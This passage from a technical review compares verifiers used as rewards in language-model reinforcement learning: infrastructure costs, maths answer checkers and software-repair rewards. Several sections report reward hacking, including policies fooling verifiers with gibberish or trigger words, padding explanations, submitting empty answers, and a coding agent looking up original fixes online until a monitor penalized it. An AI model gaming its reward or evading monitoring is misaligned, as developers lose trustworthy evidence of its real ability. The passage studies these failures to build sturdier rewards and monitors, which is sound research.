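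However, slow checks do not always delay training. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) used program verifiers with time limits of 30 and 90 seconds, in training steps that lasted about an hour. The checks ran while the model was still writing other attempts, and lowering the time limit did not shorten the step. The system also stored past verdicts, so resubmitting an unchanged program did not trigger another check. But a check that is a machine-learning job or a long simulation can take longer than the rest of the loop.

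### Platform time

An environment adds its own delays to a rollout, separate from the model's thinking and the final verdict. Graviet, Pešut and colleagues (2026), in *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, divide this platform time into four parts:

platform time = creation + readiness + sum of all actions + orchestration

Creation is the time it takes to set up a new environment, and readiness is the further wait until the agent can run its first command. Each action then involves running a command and returning the result. Orchestration is the work software does to assign and coordinate environments. Creation and readiness occur once per rollout, while action delays recur, so action delays make up a larger share of the total time as rollouts get longer.

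A July 2026 study compared single containers, hosted sandboxes, cloud virtual machines, and containers under Kubernetes, a program that distributes containers across machines. The hosted sandbox had the fastest cold starts, meaning the shortest wait for a new environment to become usable. The slowest platform's cold start took up to 110 times as long. Everyone who wrote the study works for Daytona, which sells hosted sandboxes.

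The 110-fold difference comes from tests with a minimal command. When the workload included downloading a repository, applying a patch and running tests, the virtual machine took only about 1.9 times as long as the hosted sandbox. The difference is therefore likely to be much smaller for agents that work on real repositories.

Platform time for a 150-action rollout ranged from 23.4 to 42.5 seconds. Over a million rollouts, this difference of about 19 seconds per rollout adds up to 5,316 worker-hours, where one worker-hour is one environment running for an hour. At an illustrative price of $0.20 per worker-hour, the slower platform would cost about $1,060 more. GPUs that sit idle while waiting for results may be a bigger expense.

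Small delays in each action can add up to a similar amount. An extra tenth of a second per action would add 4,167 worker-hours to the same million rollouts.

Running more environments in parallel shortens the wait but does not reduce the cost. On the slower platform, the developer pays for 11,811 worker-hours per million rollouts, whether 1,000 workers finish them in about 12 hours or 10,000 workers finish them in a little over one hour. In practice, adding workers may raise the cost, because workers sharing crowded machines and networks slow each other down.

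Graviet and colleagues used fixed commands and one set of regions and hardware. Real agents run more varied commands, often in larger repositories, so the absolute times could be quite different in other settings.

### Failures and slow rollouts

Average times also don't show the occasional rollout that holds up all the others. In *ROLLART*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) profiled an 8-billion-parameter model as it trained on software bugs with 32 H800 GPUs. A normal training step took 366 seconds. The model's writing took 54% of this time, weight updates 23% and starting environments 15%.

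In steps where some environments timed out, the average rose to 513 seconds. Resets, which prepare a fresh environment for each attempt, then took 78% of rollout time. These timeouts occurred in about one in ten production steps. Many machines were downloading container images at once, which overloaded the network. Keeping copies of the images closer to the machines brought more than 99.99% of resets under a minute. Much of the delay came from how the system delivered its environments, and the developers could remove it without changing the tests.

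Even when nothing fails, some rollouts take far longer than others, and many training systems wait for every rollout in a batch before they update the model. In *HEDDLE*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found that the slowest rollout took over four times as long as the median one. Most of the GPUs were idle while the slowest rollouts finished.

Heddle uses a small model to predict, after each step, which rollouts will be long. It gives those rollouts priority, keeps them off crowded GPUs and assigns more GPUs to each. This raised throughput by up to 2.5 times compared with existing systems. The gain comes from better use of GPUs. Heddle leaves tool execution to a separate cloud service and does not reduce the resources needed to run a test suite.

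Developers can also start more rollouts than they need and stop the rest once enough have finished. Gao and colleagues made rollouts up to 1.62 times as fast this way. But developers still pay for the abandoned attempts, and they may lose useful training data if hard tasks take longest.

### Sharing a GPU and occupying a machine

Model-based checks can share a GPU's memory reads, which environment checks cannot do. To write each token (a word or part of a word), a GPU has to read the model's weights from memory. It can process requests that arrive together as a batch and use each reading of the weights for all of them. An extra judge call on a GPU that is already running therefore adds little GPU time until the GPU runs short of memory or computing power.

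An execution changes files, starts processes and may crash, so each attempt needs an isolated environment, either a separate machine or a reserved part of one. A large server can hold several environments, but each still has to do its own computation. When AXLE went from one proof at a time to eight on its eight-processor server, throughput rose 7.3-fold. Going to sixteen increased throughput no further, and the median wait rose from 1.05 to 4.68 seconds.

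Isolation matters even more when the reward depends on how fast a program runs. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) found that other work on the same machine can distort the measured times, which may lower a program's reward. *AutoVecCoder* (2026) avoids this by giving each evaluation its own physical core and timing each program three times. This makes the reward more reliable but triples the timing work, and no other task can use the core during the evaluation.

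Batching saves money only if there are enough requests to fill the GPU. Gao and colleagues reserved four H800 GPUs for a judge with 7 billion parameters, but the GPUs were busy only 7.4% of the time. If each step took the usual 366 seconds for its batch of 128 rollouts, they paid for about 11 GPU-seconds of judging per rollout and used less than one.

In another test, the same team moved the judge to a shared service that supplies GPUs on demand. GPU use rose from 6% to 88%, and average rollout time fell from 158 to 77 seconds, partly because the four freed GPUs were given to the policy. A cost estimate that assumes a fully loaded GPU can therefore be far too low for a small training run with its own judge.

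Training can also run on GPUs that already serve customers. *ROSE* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replayed a day of real customer requests and found that the GPUs used only 19% of their computing capacity on average. Its system runs rollouts on the spare capacity and gives customers priority when traffic rises.

### What removing containers saves

Containers account for much of the overhead in software tasks. SWE-MiniSandbox replaces them with a private directory and a lightweight Python environment for each attempt, directly on the host's operating system. Yuan and colleagues trained the same 3-billion-parameter model with each setup on one server with eight B200 GPUs.

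| | Containers | SWE-MiniSandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the environment | 89 s | 24 s |
| Whole rollout, including preparation | 367 s | 273 s |
| Running the final tests | 15 s | 10 s |
| Storage for the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified | 605 GB | 89 GB |

The trained models solved similar shares of the benchmark (8.6% with containers and 9.2% without). Running without containers saved 94 seconds per rollout, 65 of them in preparation. The other 29 seconds came from the time the agent spent on the task. That saving is probably less dependable, because one of the other two models tested spent longer on the task without containers.

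The speed advantage of running without containers also disappeared when the server was overloaded. With 256 environments on one machine, rollouts took 551 seconds without containers and 431 with them. Spreading the same load across two machines cut the times to 259 seconds without containers and 416 with them.

SWE-MiniSandbox's lighter isolation also separates attempts less securely than containers do, so Yuan and colleagues advise against using it for code that may be malicious. When they graded two models' patches with both systems, SWE-MiniSandbox accepted 7 patches from one model and 11 from the other that the container system rejected. It rejected none that the container system accepted. They attribute these false positives to tasks whose tests they could not get working and had chosen to ignore.

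### Setup costs

Someone has to get the software running before an environment check can return a result. Yuan and colleagues describe an earlier collection of about 2,400 tasks that took up 6 terabytes because every task had its own container image. Another collection shared images between tasks and fitted 50,000 tasks into 295 gigabytes. Even with shared images, standard installation commands worked for only about 20,000 of those 50,000 tasks when Yuan and colleagues tried them. The team left the rest out of training, although many may have been usable with more manual work.

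Tests are a further expense. *CodeScaler* (2026) compares the time needed to choose among N programs using M newly written tests with the time needed to score them with a reward model:

tests: N × generation + M × test writing + N × M × execution

reward model: N × generation + N × scoring

With 8 programs and 16 tests, the first method requires writing the tests and running 128 executions, while the second requires 8 scoring calls. If the developer reuses the tests for later attempts, they only have to be written once, but each new program still requires 16 executions.

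Tests also need checking. *RM -RF* (2026) trained a model to predict, without building the software, how well a set of unit tests would perform. The model finished in under three hours, while building and running everything took several days. For tests written by one language model, the predicted average score was 0.29 and the actual average was 0.30. But the prediction was too low for Go programs (0.40 against an actual 0.56) and too high for Java (0.18 against 0.02), so the errors largely cancelled out. A developer looking for weak tests in a particular language could not rely on that average.

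Rule-based checks can take a lot of work to set up too. The symbolic checks took only 0.13 seconds each, but every theorem required its own verifier, and *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* needed working verifiers for about 4,700 theorems. To audit them, one of the researchers judged 177 of the policy's answers by hand and traced no errors to a faulty verifier.

Rubrics and trained judges need human labels, at least for testing. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) puts the cost of human labeling at $0.60 per item, assuming that three people spend a minute each at $12 an hour. A GPT-6 Astra judge cost $0.017 per item. At $0.60 each, human labels for the 2,586 criteria in the Sauron test would cost about $1,550, but examining a long rollout probably takes more than a minute per criterion.

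Exact checks can supply labels without human work, but they need a lot of computation. Milikic and colleagues trained their predictors on 4.84 million programs labelled by Lean. Checking that many programs with 64 workers would take about 67 days at the rate of their benchmark tests, or about 10 days at the faster rate they measured on other proofs.

Setup breaks even once the saving per verdict, multiplied by the number of verdicts, exceeds the resources spent on it. At the benchmark rates, the two-stage predictor saves about 0.9 seconds per proof compared with the Lean server, so it would have to score about 6.4 million proofs to recover the time spent on labels, not counting the GPU time for training the predictor. A large training project could reach that number, but a small one would do better to use Lean directly or start from the published models. Ning and colleagues' reusable checking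 programs typically broke even within about a dozen uses.

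## Training experiments on problems with a known answer

A verifier that costs more to run is worth using only if it trains a better model. Researchers can test this directly by training the same model several times on the same problems, changing only the verifier. They have mostly done this with maths problems, where known answers let them measure each trained model's real accuracy regardless of which verifier trained it.

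### A small model that re-checks rejections

Huang and colleagues trained Alibaba's language model Qwen2.5-7B on DeepScaleR, a collection of maths problems. Before training, the model averaged 41.0% on six maths benchmarks. Training with a rule check alone raised the average to 55.0%. In another run, a general reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters re-checked every answer that the rule had rejected, and the average reached 57.3%. The re-checking added 25.7% to the training time. The gap between the two runs did not shrink as training went on, so giving the rule-only run the same extra time would probably not have closed it.

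The gain varied across tests. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a hard school math competition, rose from 15.3% with the rule to 20.4% with the re-checker, while accuracy on a set of olympiad problems barely changed. On general science questions, where the rule recognized only 47% of correct answers, re-checking raised accuracy by 3.6 points.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, got a similar gain with less computation. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to re-check answers that the rule rejects, replying only "True" or "False". Using it added 6% to the time for each training step. The average over four benchmarks rose by 2.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B and by 2.8 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version specialized in maths. A re-checker that wrote out an analysis before its verdict did about as well, but training took 53.7 hours instead of 18.7, so most of the time a small re-checker adds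 may come from the text it writes.

The same experiments show how a strict rule slows learning. Early in training, the rule marked every attempt wrong on 50% of the problems, while language models grading the same attempts did so on only 35%. On the 15% of problems where the two differed, the policy had produced at least one correct attempt, but the rule scored every attempt zero, so GRPO learned nothing from them.

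Most of TinyV's average gain comes from one benchmark, a set of 250 problems that Xu and colleagues chose because their answers are hard to verify. The two models gained 10.0 and 6.4 points on it, but an average of only 0.2 and 1.6 points on the other three. A rule check graded those three, however, so it may have missed some of the improvement.

A much more accurate verifier can also make little difference to training. In its developers' own test, the trained verifier *xVerify* judged about 96% of maths answers correctly, compared with 87% for the rule-based Math-Verify. But Gupta and Joshi report that using xVerify as the reward improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. The gain may be small because GRPO can still work when the verifier rejects many correct answers, as long as some correct attempts in each group earn the reward.

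*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on two collections of problems, checking answers with a rule, a small trained verifier and a large general model in turn. The strong model-based verifier made much more difference on the collection whose answers were harder to check. A developer whose problems all have short numerical answers probably has little to gain from a re-checker, even one that takes little compute.

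Another option is to estimate the rule's error rate and correct the training update for it. Gupta and Joshi describe a method by Cai and colleagues that sends about 10% of the rule's rejections to a small verifier, which gives a running estimate of the false-negative rate. In a test where the checker rejected correct answers in a particular format, the method scored 31.2, versus 20.4 without the correction. With real verifiers it gained 1.2 to 2.8 points, about as much as re-checking every rejection. The correction assumes that all correct answers are equally likely to be rejected, and nobody has tested it on errors a policy can learn to trigger.

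### A verifier that scored better and trained worse

To improve on their general re-checker, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a model of the same size for verification. It was more accurate on stored answers, and it worked in training for about 450 updates. Then the reward suddenly jumped, while real accuracy, which GPT-4o measured by grading a sample of the policy's answers at each checkpoint, fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single punctuation mark or a long stretch of gibberish, which the verifier accepted as correct.

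The best checkpoint from this run averaged 55.6%, barely above the 55.0% from the rule alone. A developer who watched only the training reward would have kept a later, much worse checkpoint.

Huang and colleagues then tried 13 kinds of fake answer on a range of verifiers. Fine-tuning had made their verifier easier to fool in some ways. It accepted 35.0% of fake answers that opened with a misleading assurance, up from 21.7%. The general re-checker from the successful run accepted about 24% of answers that contained only empty symbols. The policy never exploited this weakness, perhaps because it was not capable enough to find it. A stronger policy might, so the successful run does not show that the re-checker is safe to use elsewhere.

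One version of xVerify was much more robust, accepting at most 1.1% of the fake answers in each of six main categories. It is a discriminative verifier, which returns a verdict directly, whereas the verifier that failed was generative and wrote out its reasoning first. When Huang and colleagues trained a policy with xVerify, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's grades throughout, and accuracy on the 2024 AIME ended at 21.7%.

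They suggest that a fake answer can steer the reasoning a generative verifier writes, and that training on a simple yes-or-no decision leads a model to ignore irrelevant text. Both explanations are plausible, but xVerify was also trained on different data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the output format.

### Errors added on purpose

Real verifiers make several kinds of mistake at once, so it is hard to tell which ones harm training. Egashira and colleagues avoided this problem by starting with a perfect checker for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and adding one kind of error at a time. They trained two models for 500 steps with each faulty checker, then measured how often a single attempt was correct. Before training, the models scored 20.6% and 16.2%.

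| Checker used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common LaTeX format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
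| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly slowed learning, as the theory predicts for a positive J. They still lowered scores when training stopped after a fixed number of steps. Rejecting half of all correct answers left OLMo3-7B 13.5 points behind.

Checker errors that the policy could trigger were far more harmful. In separate training runs, the Qwen model finished at 85.6% with the perfect checker and at 0.6% with the one that accepted "python". The checker that tolerated near misses also stopped providing useful feedback early. By about step 50 it was accepting nearly every wrong answer, because the policy had learned to produce near misses and earned no extra reward for exact answers.

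Egashira and colleagues halved the accepted range so that it lay entirely above or entirely below the correct answer. The checker then accepted fewer wrong answers at the start of training, but the results were worse, probably because the policy learned to give answers that were consistently too high or too low.

Policies also learned odd ways to avoid false negatives. When the checker rejected every answer written in English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo3-7B kept writing in English but added repeated words that caused the language detection program to misidentify the language.

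Training improved greatly when the trigger was less reliable. When "python" earned an undeserved reward only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the policy stopped exploiting the word and learned almost normally. This suggests that a developer may not need to catch every exploit, only enough that real attempts at the problem earn more reward.

A related test switched between the faulty checker and the perfect one. Using the perfect checker on every tenth step repaired most of the damage from the milder triggers, but preventing the "python" collapse required it on every second step. Even then, the policy usually kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work.

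The effect of an error also depends on the policy. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python", so that faulty checker did not harm it. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar contrast in experiments by Lv and colleagues, who reversed the rewards on a random share of problems. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when rewards were reversed on 40% of problems, versus 75.9% with correct rewards. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when rewards were reversed on 30% of problems, although J was still positive.

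Answer keys can also be wrong, often in ways that match the model's own mistakes. Zhu and Kang, whose work Gupta and Joshi also review, replaced correct reference answers with a model's wrong ones. Average accuracy fell by 1.5 points when they did this for 10% of the problems and by 9.8 points when they did it for all of them. Correcting the training update for the error rate did not help, even when the method used the true rate. Rechecking the answer keys was the only remedy that worked.

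### An exact verifier, degraded one stage at a time

Word triggers are artificial, but *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) studied flaws that a developer might introduce by taking an ordinary shortcut. In its task, an access policy allows or blocks a tool's action based on ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and any earlier violations. The model has to explain which features caused the decision.

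There are only 124,416 possible combinations of features, so a program can examine all of them and list every smallest set of features that would force the decision. The exact reward compares the model's explanation with these sets and takes off points for missing a relevant feature or citing an irrelevant one.

The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against each version of the verifier, then scored it with the exact version. The model scored 0.731 before training. Where the table gives two scores, they come from runs with different random seeds.

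| Verifier used in training | Exact score after training |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Uses an outdated policy with one rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model reads the explanation | 0.865 |
| Cannot tell certain related features apart | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Checks only the "allow" or "block" decision | 0.714 |
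| Gives credit for relevant features, ignores irrelevant ones | 0.692 |
| Gives credit if the cited features would force the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |

The two verifiers at the bottom of the table did not penalize irrelevant features, and the policy learned to cite almost everything. In one run, the verifier gave a score of 0.940 when the exact score was 0.667. The outdated policy did no measurable harm because it still ranked explanations in nearly the right order. Its scores were about 0.3 too low by the end, but a uniform underestimate does not affect GRPO-style training.

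Arunkumar and colleagues therefore recommend auditing how often a verifier prefers the worse of two explanations. The audit needs only prepared examples, not a training run. The verifier that checked only the decision did no better than chance (50.4% errors, with ties counted as half), while the one at the bottom of the table was wrong 20.8% of the time. At the same ranking error rate, a verifier that scored too generously did about 2.3 times as much damage as one that scored too strictly.

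The damage was smaller in a second implementation. In the original runs, the model trained with the verifier at the bottom of the table performed 0.218 worse than with exact training. In ten further runs with different software, models and settings, the drop was between 0.017 and 0.096, and five attempts to explain the difference failed. The model still did worse in all ten runs, so the audit seems better at predicting what will go wrong than at predicting how large the drop will be.

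### Collapse against language-model judges

The language model in that experiment only had to find which features an explanation cited. Judges that decide whether a whole answer is correct have performed worse. In one case that Gupta and Joshi review, a judge tended to accept answers that merely began as if a chain of reasoning would follow. By the end of training, 94% of the policy's outputs were such openings with no solution.

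The outcome can also depend on chance. In experiments by Li, Wu and Liu, five of ten otherwise identical runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly because the policy learned within about 170 steps to submit empty answers. The other five runs used the same judge and did not collapse, so one successful run is weak evidence that a judge can withstand training.

Training the judge to reject known exploits cut the average number of false positives per run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight of the collapses seen on two datasets. But a new search found text that fooled the improved judges between 9% and 31% of the time.

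Using a more accurate judge offers some protection. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison in which judges with an accuracy of 81% or less left the policy worse than before training, while judges at 92% or more improved it. But accuracy alone is a crude guide, as the fine-tuned verifier in Huang and colleagues' experiment showed. For problems with a known answer, the safest arrangement in these experiments was to check every answer with a rule and use a model to re-check only those the rule rejected, though this also failed when the model was easy enough to fool.

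### Models that grade themselves

A policy can also train without an answer key. The usual method samples several attempts at a problem, treats the most common answer as correct, and rewards the attempts that agree with it. The check needs almost no computation beyond generating the attempts.

Training on majority votes works better at first than the accuracy of the votes would suggest. In experiments by Zuo and colleagues, the most common answer was correct on only 37% of problems at the start, yet 92% of the individual rewards were right. Suppose ten attempts produce one wrong answer three times and seven other wrong answers once each. The three matching attempts are wrongly rewarded, but the other seven correctly receive no reward. On a small set of problems, this training raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 2024 AIME from 12.9% to 40.2%.

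Longer training runs on larger datasets have failed. As the policy's answers become more consistent, its wrong answers also become more uniform and receive more undeserved rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within roughly 260 steps, while the reward itself kept rising. In a wider comparison, every reward that a model computed from its own outputs eventually led to collapse, and even the most stable runs failed by around 1,000 steps.

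Average accuracy can hide the early stages of this decline. In one set of experiments, the models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and gained the ability to solve only 0.7%. Their average accuracy on a single attempt still stayed level or improved, because they had become more consistent on problems they could already solve.

A small amount of outside checking can prevent the collapse. In *JURY-RL*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) sampled eight answers to each problem and checked only the most common one, so one proof check covers all eight attempts. A system translates that answer into Lean and tries to prove it. If the proof succeeds, the attempts with that answer earn the reward.

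The table gives the average score over nine benchmarks after training on 7,500 maths problems.

| Source of the reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known answers | 35.56 | 31.53 | 43.90 |
| Most common answer, with Lean check | 35.40 | 31.85 | 43.90 |
| Language-model judge | 33.98 | 30.88 | 41.61 |
| Most common answer alone | 32.64 | 30.92 | 41.42 |

Training with the Lean system matched training with known answers, despite the system's translation errors. The judge missed fewer correct answers than the Lean system did, but about 24% of the answers it accepted were wrong, a larger share than for the Lean system.

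The match also depends on the reward given when Lean finds no proof. Giving every attempt a reward of zero lowered the Qwen3-1.7B score to 33.48, because the policy learned nothing from those problems. Rewarding the most common answer anyway lowered it to 28.26, which is worse than using no Lean check.

Chen and colleagues instead rank the less common answers by popularity. Suppose four attempts answer A, three answer B and one answers C, and Lean cannot prove A. With their settings, each B gets a reward of about +0.09, each A almost exactly zero and C about −0.25. The policy moves towards B, which may also be wrong, but it does not become more confident in A.

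Getting known answers for some of the problems can also work. Gupta and Joshi report that answers for 20% of the problems prevented a collapse when they chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random.

### Detailed feedback and bare verdicts

All of these verifiers return a number. A system that revises its work can also use an explanation of what went wrong, which takes more work to produce. In a 2025 ICLR paper, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati tested whether GPT-4 benefited from such explanations on number puzzles, graph coloring and planning problems. An exact outside checker improved the results considerably, while GPT-4's criticism of its own answers made them much worse. Simply asking GPT-4 to try again whenever the checker rejected an answer kept most of the improvement, so for these tasks a reliable verdict mattered more than detailed feedback.

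One possible reason is that models do not make full use of good advice. In *Feedback Friction* (2025), Jiang and colleagues gave models targeted feedback from another model that could see nearly complete correct solutions. The models improved over repeated attempts but still fell short of the accuracy that the feedback should have allowed. Neither study changed the models' weights, and both used models that are now old. Newer ones may respond to feedback better.

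Detailed feedback can help when it is used to train the model's weights. In the access-policy experiment, the verifier that checked only the decision gave no usable signal on 137 of 150 steps, because nearly every attempt already had the decision right. The exact verifier also scored the reasons, and the model trained with it improved from 0.731 to an average of 0.871. But the two verifiers that scored the reasons without penalizing irrelevant ones produced worse results than the verifier that checked only the decision.

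The same risk applies to models that score each step of a solution. Gupta and Joshi report that a policy trained on such a model's scores fell from 71.1% to 31.2% on school maths problems. They avoided this by using the step scores only when every attempt in a group had failed. In those cases a pass/fail check gives GRPO no training signal, so even imperfect step scores add information.

### Gains from random rewards

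*Spurious Rewards*, by Shao and colleagues, casts doubt on the assumption behind verifier comparisons that any improvement comes from the information in the reward. Gupta and Joshi discuss the paper at length. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points when it was trained with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. The theory predicts no consistent improvement from a random reward, because its J is zero. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse, and the Qwen model's gains largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME.

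Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, a safeguard in GRPO that limits how much one update can change each token's probability. The limit is proportional to that probability, so with a limit of 20%, a token at 2% can rise only to 2.4%, while a token at 90% can rise to 100%. Clipping may therefore favor whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons in the style of computer code, which suits these problems, and random rewards could have strengthened that habit.

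Wu and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the MATH-500 problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could complete the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. If so, training with a random reward might mainly help the model recall memorized answers. On a new benchmark that the model could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

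*Exploration vs. Exploitation* (2026) disputes the clipping explanation. It calculates that the bias from clipping is too small to teach a model anything. It also finds that random rewards improve some models outside the Qwen family, and it attributes the gains to the strength of the model. The three studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings, so the dispute remains open. The evidence for contamination is the most direct, but contamination does not easily explain gains in models that have not memorized the benchmark.

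The dispute affects much of the evidence on verifiers. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. Most tasks are mathematical, few policies have more than 32 billion parameters, and several central results come from a single seed. Differences of two or three points, like those from re-checking rejections, could change with another seed or model family. The collapses are too large to dismiss as effects of the seed or model family, and Egashira and colleagues saw the same pattern with three seeds and with a 32-billion-parameter model.

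Contamination probably distorts the total gain from training more than it distorts the difference between two verifiers, since both runs start from the same model. It could still hide a real difference if the model can recall the answers whichever verifier is used. A run with random rewards and a test on problems written after the model's release would show how much of the improvement comes from the verifier.

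## Training experiments on software repair

Software repair allows a more direct comparison than maths, because a developer can run a patch against tests or have a model read the same patch. Most of these experiments score the finished agent on SWE-bench Verified, using the official tests for its 500 bugs. Rajan found that those tests accept some wrong patches, so the scores are slightly too high.

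### Choosing among finished attempts

A verifier can help without any training, by picking the best of several attempts. In *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a 32-billion-parameter agent made 26 attempts at each bug in SWE-bench Verified. The agent solved 34.4% of the bugs with a single attempt, and 64.4% had at least one correct attempt among the 26. The team then compared two verifiers that each chose one patch per bug without access to the official tests.

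The first verifier uses a model trained to write tests. This model explores the repository and writes a script of ten tests that try to reproduce the bug and cover related cases. The verifier keeps the patches that do best on the project's existing tests and ranks them by how many of the new tests they pass. The second verifier is a 14-billion-parameter model that reads the bug report, the patch and the full log of the agent's work, then predicts "yes" or "no". Its score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of both answers.

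The test writer reached 43.7% and the reader 42.8%, and both stopped improving as the number of attempts grew. The test writer's tests rarely separated good patches from bad ones. On most bugs, fewer than 20% of the tests gave different results for the top-ranked correct and incorrect patches. Many tests did not reproduce the bug, and many others failed on the correct fix, mainly because they contained errors. On a small share of bugs, up to 10% of the tests passed a wrong patch and failed a correct one.

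The agent's description of its own work could sway the reader. When the reader accepted a wrong patch for the maths library SymPy, it gave the most weight to the agent's claims to have reproduced the issue and handled edge cases. However, a reader trained on patches alone did worse, scoring 37.6%. Leaving out only the agent's stated reasoning lowered the score to 41.4%, so most of the loss from using patches alone probably came from removing the commands and their output, which are legitimate evidence.

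Combining the two verifiers raised the score to 51.0%. The combined method keeps only the patches that the reader scored highest, ranks them by test results, and breaks ties with the reader's score. It achieved a little over half of the possible gain from choosing among 26 attempts, while each verifier alone achieved less than a third. Extra tests were also a better use of computation than extra patches. Starting from 47.6%, five more rounds of test writing raised the combined score to 49.3%, while five more repair attempts raised it to 48.4%.

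### Why a good selector can be a bad reward

*SWE-RM* trained a reader on far more data and used its scores as a reward. Researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Alibaba collected over 400,000 rollouts, kept about 100,000 usable ones, and labeled each by running tests. They then trained a 30-billion-parameter model to predict the label from the log and the patch. Once trained, the model needs neither tests nor a reference patch. By choosing among 32 attempts, it raised the share of bugs solved by the agent Qwen3-Coder-Max from 67.0% to 74.6%. DeepSWE's earlier verifier, which writes and runs its own tests, reached 67.6%.

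A reader that helps choose better patches does not necessarily work as a training reward. Two early versions improved selection by similar amounts, 4.7 percentage points for version A and 4.5 for version B. When the researchers used them as rewards, the policy trained with A improved steadily and the one trained with B collapsed.

Selection depends only on which attempt gets the highest score, whereas reinforcement learning uses the score of every attempt. A verifier that ranks one correct patch first but scores the others almost at random can therefore work well for selection but poorly for training. To measure scoring across all attempts, the researchers used AUC, the chance that a verifier scores a randomly chosen correct attempt above a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 50% for guessing. A's AUC was 9.5 percentage points higher than B's.

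A was also about three times better calibrated. If only 60% of the attempts scored 0.9 are correct, the policy receives too much reward for the other 40%. More training data improved calibration. The average gap between score and actual success was 0.481 for a reader trained on 500 examples, about seven times the gap for one trained on 100,000.

B was worse at both calibration and ranking, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects. The versions also learned from different data: A's examples came from several agents and sources, with two correct attempts for every wrong one, while B's came from one source, with four wrong attempts for every correct one. Calibration may matter less than *SWE-RM* suggests, since its mathematical argument uses a simpler training rule than its experiments. The experiments compare scores within a group, as GRPO does, which cancels errors that raise or stretch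 all the scores equally but not errors that differ between attempts at the same bug.

### Tests and model scores in one reward

The same researchers then trained a 30-billion-parameter policy with three kinds of reward: tests, model scores, and both together. In the combined reward, an attempt that passes the tests earns 1 plus the model score, and a finished attempt that fails earns only the model score. Since model scores range from 0 to 1, a failing attempt cannot earn more than a passing one. An unfinished attempt loses half a point.

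On SWE-bench Verified, the policy trained with the combined reward solved 54.8% of bugs, compared with 51.8% for the policy trained with tests alone. With the model's score alone, the policy improved faster at first but performed worse by the end of training than with the combined reward. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on four other benchmarks.

| Reward used in training | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
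|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| Tests only | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| SWE-RM only | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Poorly calibrated reader only | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

SWE-RM alone matched the tests on these benchmarks. The poorly calibrated model did far worse, but it had trained on only 5,000 examples, so its failure can't be attributed to calibration alone.

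The combined reward probably helps most when all attempts in a group fail or all pass, because the model's scores can still differ between attempts with the same test result. But in those groups the policy learns only from the model's scores, even when they differ only slightly.

A separate reward model may not be necessary. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had the policy compare the quality of debugging in pairs of its own attempts with the same test result. They used these comparisons to add a bonus to the reward, small enough that it never reverses the order set by the tests. The bonus improved both the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models they trained.

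An exact check can also give more detailed feedback. The program verifier in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* tries to prove that a program meets its specification for every input. The reward is the weighted share of the required proofs that succeed, so a partly correct program earns partial credit. In the version of the task that also required a repository patch, training raised the share of unseen issues the agent resolved from 59.6% to 72.5%, as judged by each project's withheld tests. This approach needs a formal specification, which most repositories lack.

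A model can also correct rewards that an agent earned by cheating. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team trained a coding agent with real tests and found that it learned to look up the original fix online or in project records. The tests cannot detect this, so the team added a monitor that reads the log of each attempt and penalizes suspicious steps. A reviewing agent regularly added newly discovered tricks to the monitor's list of tricks.

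Averaged over three benchmarks, the share of attempts that passed the tests and triggered the monitor fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share that passed without triggering it rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The overall pass rate, which is the sum of the two, fell from about 69% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at test results would have preferred the agent that cheated. However, the same monitor supplied both the penalty and the final score, so any cheating it missed would count as a legitimate pass.

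### Reading the repository instead of running it

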